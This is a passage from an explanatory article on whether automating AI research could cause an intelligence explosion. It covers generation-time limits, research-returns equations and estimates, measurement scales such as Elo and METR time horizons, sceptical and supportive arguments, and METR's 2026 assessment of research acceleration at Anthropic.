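Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades to design, while a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but he expects the improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

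Suppose that no doubling in the four-year example can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months.

| Years since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed if every doubling takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
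| 4 | Infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 6 | None | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 | None | 537 million | 32 |

With a minimum doubling time of three months, the speed never becomes infinite. From year 3.5 onwards it grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, so it increases sixteenfold each year. By year 4 the machines reach a speed that two-year doublings would reach only in year 10. If the minimum were a year, the speed after ten years would be 512 times the original instead of 537 million times.

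Ord expects a real explosion, if one happens, to go through similar phases. Growth starts as an exponential driven by human researchers. It becomes super-exponential while AI systems take over the work and shorten the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which eventually flattens as it nears some ceiling. The middle phase might last long enough for a singular equation to fit it well, so a good fit wouldn't show that there is no floor, because the generation time might not have reached it yet.

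The fast exponential assumes that each pass brings the same percentage gain. If each pass added only a fixed amount, growth would settle into a straight line once passes reached their minimum length. Whether the percentage gains hold up depends on how quickly research gets harder, which is an input to the equations.

Ord doesn't think growth is necessarily safe just because it is finite. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. Wiblin (2026) reports that in an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord thought recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the word "probably".

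### Why the choice of scale matters

All these equations need a number for capability, and the shape of the curve can depend on the measure chosen. Chess is a good example because it has an agreed rating system, the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another should score about 64 per cent against them.

The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen along a nearly straight line while computing power grew exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil recalled that computers had been gaining about 45 points a year, which led him to predict that one would overtake the world champion in 1998. Deep Blue did so in 1997. CITP's second post on the singularity was more sceptical. It called the Elo rating the "natural measure" of skill at chess and suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring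 only linear gains in its ability to design others. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which is "barely more than linear".

The model behind Elo ratings gives each player a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord points out that Elo ratings measure the logarithm of strength, so every 400 points gained multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The table follows an imaginary program whose rating rises 50 points a year while its opponent's stays the same.

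| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in points and exponential in odds, and it levels off in score. All three columns describe the same games. Nothing in chess makes one of them the true measure of skill, though each is convenient for some purpose.

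CITP's forecast changes in the same way. If intelligence I grows roughly as t log t, then S = exp(I), which is related to I as odds are to Elo points, grows roughly as t^t, which eventually overtakes any exponential. The forecast that seemed to rule out an explosion therefore describes super-exponential growth on another scale, even though the machines' abilities are the same. As the post says, Good had no basis for the word "unquestionably", but the straight line in chess can't show that self-improvement would be slow.

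If a quantity passes every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can become infinite without the other. Researchers who use similar measures will agree about whether and when growth becomes infinite, even if they disagree about whether it is exponential before then.

With other pairs of measures, one can go to infinity while the other stays finite. Engineers often record the average time a system runs between failures. If a system becomes perfectly reliable on some date, that average goes to infinity, but the percentage of tasks it gets right only reaches 100. An infinity of this kind could actually happen without any strange consequences. Ord makes the same point about the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before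 a system becomes unreliable. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses, but the system might still learn slowly, lack originality or fail at harder problems.

The equations for computing speed have this weakness too. An infinitely fast machine could solve any problem that needs only more calculation, but Ord doubts that present methods would make it good at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Hanson's remark that computer power isn't smartness therefore applies even to a model in which computing speed becomes infinite.

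Generation time avoids much of this difficulty, because people can measure it in months without agreeing on what intelligence is. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long each pass takes, especially the initial training of a model and the later training in which it practises on problems with checkable answers. Companies run several loops at once, some lasting years and others seconds, so they would have to report the slow ones separately. Otherwise, a company could report a short average even if the step limiting its progress had not become any faster.

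## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Two opposing tendencies determine the exponent, and therefore whether growth fades or explodes. As AI systems improve, they can do more of the research needed to improve them further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the AI systems' capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

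Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that returns diminish. They disagree about how steeply, and about whether better software can make up for it while the number of chips stays the same.

### The research equation

Most recent estimates start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. As Ord writes it:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computing.
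- L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produce half the percentage growth once A has doubled.

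With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth falls as A rises. In Jones's model the economy keeps growing only because the number of researchers does. AI could change this. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting that into the equation gives:

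dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1, and growth accelerates, whenever λ is larger than β.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. The group assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress. The table compares their case with exponential growth and with a case where λ is only 0.62, so r = 0.61.

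| Total improvement in A | Months if r = 1.39 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| 32 times | 14.1 | 22.5 | 41.5 |
| 1,024 times | 17.7 | 45 | 202 |

When r is 1.39, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start. When r is 0.61, each doubling takes 31 per cent longer than the one before. Progress never stops, but a thousandfold improvement takes nearly 17 years.

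The accelerating case soon reaches the limit Ord describes, the generation time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, but the third doubling in their example takes only 2.6 months. If no doubling could take less than three months, progress would never exceed one and a half times its starting speed. Developers could avoid this limit by improving a model after its initial training, or by gaining more than one doubling from each training run.

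A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is probably because the ratio λ/β can be estimated from past data much more accurately than either number alone. If percentage growth stays constant while research labour and technology both increase, L^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. The ratio λ/β is then the number of times technology has doubled for each doubling of research labour. Many papers, including that of Chan and colleagues, call this ratio r, though "returns ratio" is a clearer name. It isn't the same as Ord's exponent, but the two exceed 1 in exactly the same cases.

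If the returns ratio stays at 1.39 but λ is 1, β must be 0.72. Ord's exponent then falls to 1.28, so the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

### The complexity brake and the cost of Moore's law

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research gets harder as scientists look more deeply into a natural system, because they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". They thought that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought, so they expected the brake to delay it well past Kurzweil's date of 2045.

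Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be that complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. He calculated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain, and said that much of the brain repeats the same patterns. The genome's size limits how long a description of the design has to be, but the design can still be hard to discover or understand, since even a very short computer program can behave in ways that nobody can predict. Developers have since trained language models without first understanding the brain. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it held back AI less than Allen and Greaves expected.

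Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the difficulty directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

The 18-fold increase in research that sceptics often cite has to be compared with the growth in chip density. Over the same four decades or so, density doubled more than twenty times, while research doubled only a little over four times. The returns ratio for chips is therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. For the American economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply a ratio of only about a third. So in some fields, output can grow much faster than research effort even as research becomes much harder.

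The ratio for chips doesn't apply directly to AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's team measured research by money spent, which pays for equipment as well as people. An AI system that improves software on a fixed stock of chips adds labour but no equipment, so its returns should be lower.

### Chollet and Thorstad

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. He noted that very intelligent people don't achieve much in isolation, and that no individual human has designed something more intelligent than a human. He attributed progress to civilisation as a whole, over many lifetimes. He added that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet it seems to advance at a steady pace even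 though the number of scientists grows exponentially, which he attributed to bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

This objection works well against Good's picture of a single machine that redesigns itself. It is weaker if a company runs a million copies of an AI system, since the copies could share discoveries and divide up the work much as a civilisation does. Chollet's comparison with science also depends on the scale used to measure progress, just as judgements about the progress of chess programs do.

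In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gave five reasons to doubt that machines will rapidly become far more intelligent than people. The first was that a claim so unlike ordinary experience needs very good evidence, which he thought its supporters had not provided. That seems right about the arguments of Good and Vinge, which contain no measurements of research returns. Later papers do contain some, so the question now is how good those measurements are.

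Thorstad's second argument was that good ideas become harder to find. As with chips, this difficulty has to be weighed against the growth of research labour. His third was that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes nine-tenths of a project instantaneous but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the project finishes only ten times faster. This argument doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find, so a high returns ratio for the automated part doesn't refute it.

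He also pointed to the physical limits on computing, but these may be too distant to prevent an explosion from starting. His last argument was that exponentially more computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. This argument has the same problem of scale as Chollet's comparison, but it is stronger if one measures performance by research output, because a machine that needs ten times the computing to do slightly more research would not keep the loop going.

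### Returns on reinvested thought

Chalmers defended Good's argument in 2010 by stating the assumption it needs, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equally large increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In support, he observed that a fairly small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone invents the computer or nothing important. The example shows that ability matters a great deal for some inventions, but not that the gains stay proportional, which sceptics deny.

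In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) rephrased the question as how much a mind gains from the mental work it invests in improving itself. He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to explain why a threshold matters, not as evidence that minds behave like uranium. In the reactor, k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. When k was below 1, the reaction levelled off. At 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes, and Fermi could shut it down calmly. A small share of neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

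He then set out three positions:

- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. For many problems in computer science, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908. If it adds that to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds barely change the figure.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the world economy to double every month to year.
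- If k is well above 1, an AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky preferred the third position. He argued that intelligence did not become exponentially harder to improve during human evolution, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans could never use the benefits of farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. He therefore expected its growth curve to be much steeper than ours.

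The second point identifies a real difference between AI and every earlier technology. The first is weaker evidence because evolution's steps show how hard it was for natural selection to improve intelligence below the human level, while AI researchers need to know how hard it is to improve it above that level with very different methods. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged this weakness by calling the argument greatly oversimplified.

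### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, tried to replace such analogies with data. They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. They concluded from the historical rate of improvement in algorithms that each software improvement could speed up further research enough to overcome diminishing returns.

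Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden went on to model the speed and size of the result in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They used returns ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. Because the range of ratios includes both slowdown and rapid explosion, these probabilities depend largely on how likely they considered each value. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) more cautiously concludes from the most detailed study then available, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, that the returns may be high enough but the evidence is inconclusive.

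Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three fields of AI research. The central estimates of the returns ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues also explain why the central estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. A more serious problem is that the data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some improvements work well only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little. If researchers credit such gains to ideas alone, they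 overestimate what ideas would achieve on a fixed number of chips.

The estimates could also err in the other direction. Most cover only the initial training of a model and leave out later improvements, such as further training and better tools. They also assume that a more capable AI is equivalent only to proportionally more ordinary researchers, although one exceptional researcher might make a discovery that many mediocre ones never would.

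### Whether a fixed number of chips is enough

Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments.

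In their summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson and Eth respond that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient too, so the same chips could run more of them. But Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if experiments must grow along with the models they inform.

Suppose a company's chips can support 100 experiments at a time, each a hundredth the size of its main training run, and its software then becomes ten times more efficient. If experiments at the old level of capability are still informative, the company can now run 1,000 at a time. But the main run also achieves ten times as much with the same chips. If experiments must stay at a hundredth the size of the main run, the company can still run only 100, despite having far more AI researchers with ideas to test.

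The available data can't show which case is more realistic. In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments have to scale with the largest models. However, researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI systems might find ways to predict more.

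Experiments also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated an agent that searches for useful ideas by testing them one at a time. A more intelligent agent chooses better ideas to test, but each test takes just as long. If one idea in ten is useful, an agent that uses judgement to pick a useful idea a tenth of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds in 19 per cent of its tests. An agent with perfect judgement succeeds every time, so it finds useful ideas about five times as fast, and extra intelligence cannot make it any faster.

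The limit follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of test. A cleverer researcher might also invent quicker tests or learn more from each one. His result fits drug trials better than software, and he accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, where tests are fast.

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI also helped to produce more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions in software alone from those that also involve chip design and chip production, which would be slower because factories take years to build. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek showed in 2026 how such loops can reinforce each other. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in software makes software progress 0.8 per cent faster and hardware progress 0.4 per cent faster, while a 1 per cent gain in hardware makes them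 0.4 and 0.5 per cent faster. Neither loop could sustain itself alone. But if software gains 1 per cent while hardware gains 0.7 per cent, software progress becomes about 1.08 per cent faster and hardware progress 0.75 per cent faster. Progress accelerates because the speed of each technology's progress has risen by a larger percentage than the technology itself.

### Many researchers or better ones

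The research equation treats labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

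Tadepalli divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research each chip can do on tasks that AI has already learned, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly and then waits for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks.

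In his formula, research output depends heavily on how many tasks still need people. He assumes that a gain on one task can partly make up for slowness on another, and that people move to the tasks AI can't do. Even with unlimited computing, automating half the tasks increases research output at most about sixfold. Automating 90 per cent increases it by up to about 370 times, far more than the tenfold limit in the simple bottleneck example, where the human part of the project never speeds up.

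In this model, an explosion requires the returns ratios for efficiency and capability to both be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew values at random from the uncertain inputs, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws.

That 49 per cent mostly reflects uncertainty about how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. Published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether they would prevent an explosion that AI labour could otherwise support.

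Ord suggests that a model of efficiency alone gives a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also choose to become more intelligent. Tadepalli's result qualifies this. The bound holds if AI can already do all the research, but until then, a model that ignores the remaining human tasks can overstate the acceleration.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates without any further growth in chips or staff if the product is above 1:

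1. The returns ratio. They set this at 1, because algorithms became about three times more efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled.
2. The increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests.
3. The number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a given proportion. The value is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase.

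The product reaches 1 if one more point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the earlier one, in February 2025, nobody had shown that AI made engineers more productive overall. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent needed.

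The paper lists other published values for some of these inputs, and using them changes the answer. The table shows the product for three levels of productivity gain. The lower two are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Product if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Product if they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
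| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the paper's own assumptions, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. With Ho's higher 2026 estimate of algorithmic progress, it would already sustain itself, but only if the fourfold gain is also correct, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely an overestimate. People often misjudge how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up the part of research that waits for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves, so a loop that is too weak now might become strong enough later.

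The futurist Ramez Naam calculated in September 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would fall short by that much if the productivity gain were about 1.3 to 1.6 times instead of four. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore result from differing trust in engineers' reports of their own productivity.

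Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. He concludes that AI is far from carrying out weeks of connected research by itself. The records are good evidence that full automation had not arrived by July 2026, when they end, but weaker evidence about the returns after full automation, which the research equation describes. METR's findings of November 2026 suggest that partial automation already has a substantial effect at Anthropic.

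The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubted that an explosion was likely. They showed that each unit of AI progress had cost more research money than the last, and they inferred from their model that ideas in AI were probably getting harder to find. The cost rises partly because of how the index measures progress. If 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in computing or efficiency, each extra point takes about 17 per cent more computing or efficiency than the last, even if ideas are no harder to find. If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero, but it has to be larger than λ to rule out an explosion.

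The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the other side, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly, because in both a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. Current systems already work about ten times as fast as people, and they don't sleep. He estimated that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, based on dividing the text the chips can generate in a day by the amount an AI system produces on a day-long research task.

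Patel's case depends on AI research being as easy to check as mathematics. That is plausible for making a program run faster, but much less plausible for deciding which new design will work in a model that takes months to train. His figures also describe a single jump in research labour, which doesn't change the exponent r.

A single jump in research labour could still matter enormously. Suppose it increases 50-fold at once, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.89, so r is 0.61 and growth must slow. Progress starts at seven times its old speed and takes about a year to return to the old speed. If chips and experiments don't limit progress, software improves about 150-fold in that year, compared with about sevenfold at the old pace.

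## Whether measured AI progress is speeding up

If AI systems already speed up the research that produces their successors, records of AI capabilities should show it. Two public records, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, are long enough to be useful, and both show faster growth since 2024. In November 2026, METR reported a further acceleration inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

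### What a time horizon counts

Most tests of AI systems stop being useful within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The best system scored 13.4 per cent when the test came out in early 2025, and a later leader, Gemini 3.1, scored 44.7 per cent. As scores approach 100 per cent, a test stops measuring progress, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones.

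METR avoids this by grading each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR's original study of 2025 put very different tasks on one scale. The shortest took software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, while the hardest were research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each system's results, which can be written as:

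p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is 50 per cent. A system with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks in METR's collection that take a person an hour, most of which involve software. This doesn't mean that the system works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in an hour.

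METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, which is one doubling about every five months. The doubling time is about 196 days when calculated from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These figures suggest that growth sped up, but the shorter periods contain fewer models, so one unusually good model can change the result more. A March 2026 correction to METR's analysis lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

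### Why long horizons are hard to measure

By spring 2026 the best systems had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a system completes 70 per cent of them. The formula then gives a horizon of 19 hours if b is 1 and 33 hours if b is 0.6. If the true success rate is 75 per cent, the horizons are 24 and 50 hours. The lowest and highest of these estimates are 1.4 doublings apart, which is four to six months of progress if horizons double every three to four months.

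Longer tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive to produce because METR needs to know how long people take to do them. A 100-hour task takes a skilled person two and a half working weeks, and one person's time doesn't reliably predict how long others would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. If the measured time horizon stopped rising now, the reason might be only that METR had run out of hard tasks.

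### What the Epoch index counts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 tests, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Calculating it doesn't require timing people at work. Its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each test, and predicts the model's score on a test from the gap between them. A model can get an index score even if it has taken only some of the tests, according to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

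Like a chess rating, the index rises in a straight line when the odds of success grow exponentially, and curves upwards when they grow faster than exponentially.

The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent in METR's time horizons in October 2024. METR's own doubling times imply a larger change, so the size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction.

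Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch put Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of 14 or 15 points a year, that interval spans about half a year of progress.

### One step up or a rate that keeps rising

Growth can speed up without becoming super-exponential. If the growth rate doubles once and then stays the same, growth is exponential before and after the change. A strengthening feedback loop would instead keep raising the rate. A company might also make one sudden gain, perhaps by building an unusually large model, and then return to its old rate.

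The table shows how many points an imaginary index would gain in each case if it had previously risen by 15 points a year.

| Years since the change | Old rate continues | One jump of 15 points, then the old rate | Rate doubles once | Rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 90 | 180 |

After one year the last three columns are identical, even though only the last describes super-exponential growth. After two years they differ by at least 15 points, enough to tell them apart despite errors of a few points. A single year of fast progress therefore can't show that the rate will keep rising.

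Progress since 2023 looks more like a single step up than a continuous acceleration. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared several curves for each of four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines worked best, one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate.

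Kurzweil's law predicts changes of method like this, in which a new S-curve takes over from an old one. But any speedup from the change might be temporary. Developers at first used only a small share of their computing to train models to reason, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing. Once it becomes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

As of September 2026, public models had shown neither a slowdown nor a further acceleration. Epoch estimated at the time that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year, which is indistinguishable from Epoch's estimate given the uncertainty in each score.

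### METR's study of Anthropic

Companies use their newest models for research before anyone outside can test them, so an acceleration caused by AI should appear first in internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on such data. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The material they received included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and the efficiency of algorithms, records of code and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews, according to the assessment's description, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

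The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bowne-Anderson's notes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the scores and compares their slopes. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

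METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely, because diminishing returns and the need for more computing should hold progress back, and this makes its finding a little more credible. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

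METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Earlier in the year, when only Mythos was ahead of the trend, Todd had suggested that the cause might be an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not sustain. METR's conclusion counts against that explanation.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder, because no one can observe the same year without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October, though METR called this figure very uncertain. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

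Anthropic told METR that its models helped with research mostly as assistants, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

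AI assistance can double the speed of research even if each further improvement in the assistant adds less speed than the one before. A doubled rate is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, as both Naam and Cunningham's group calculated.

### How far the study can be trusted

The public can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of what it had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than they should on a question this important. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

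Anthropic and METR both had interests in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it depends on AI companies for access to their systems. However, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how much research had already sped up, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to please the company.

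The choice of tasks may exaggerate the acceleration. The index consists mainly of easily checked problems that models can practise on, and progress could be much slower in choosing a research direction or judging an unclear result.

The comparison may also start from an unusually slow period, as METR noted. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and later by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If temporary problems slowed the company in the earlier years and 14 points would have been normal, the real acceleration is about 1.4 times. Anthropic might also have been catching up with its competitors, and its rate could then double without the whole field moving any faster. The 95 per cent interval doesn't account for these possibilities, because it reflects only the scatter of the scores around the two lines.

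METR's figure could also be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in the most recent data, and METR thought the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### What the unreleased models changed

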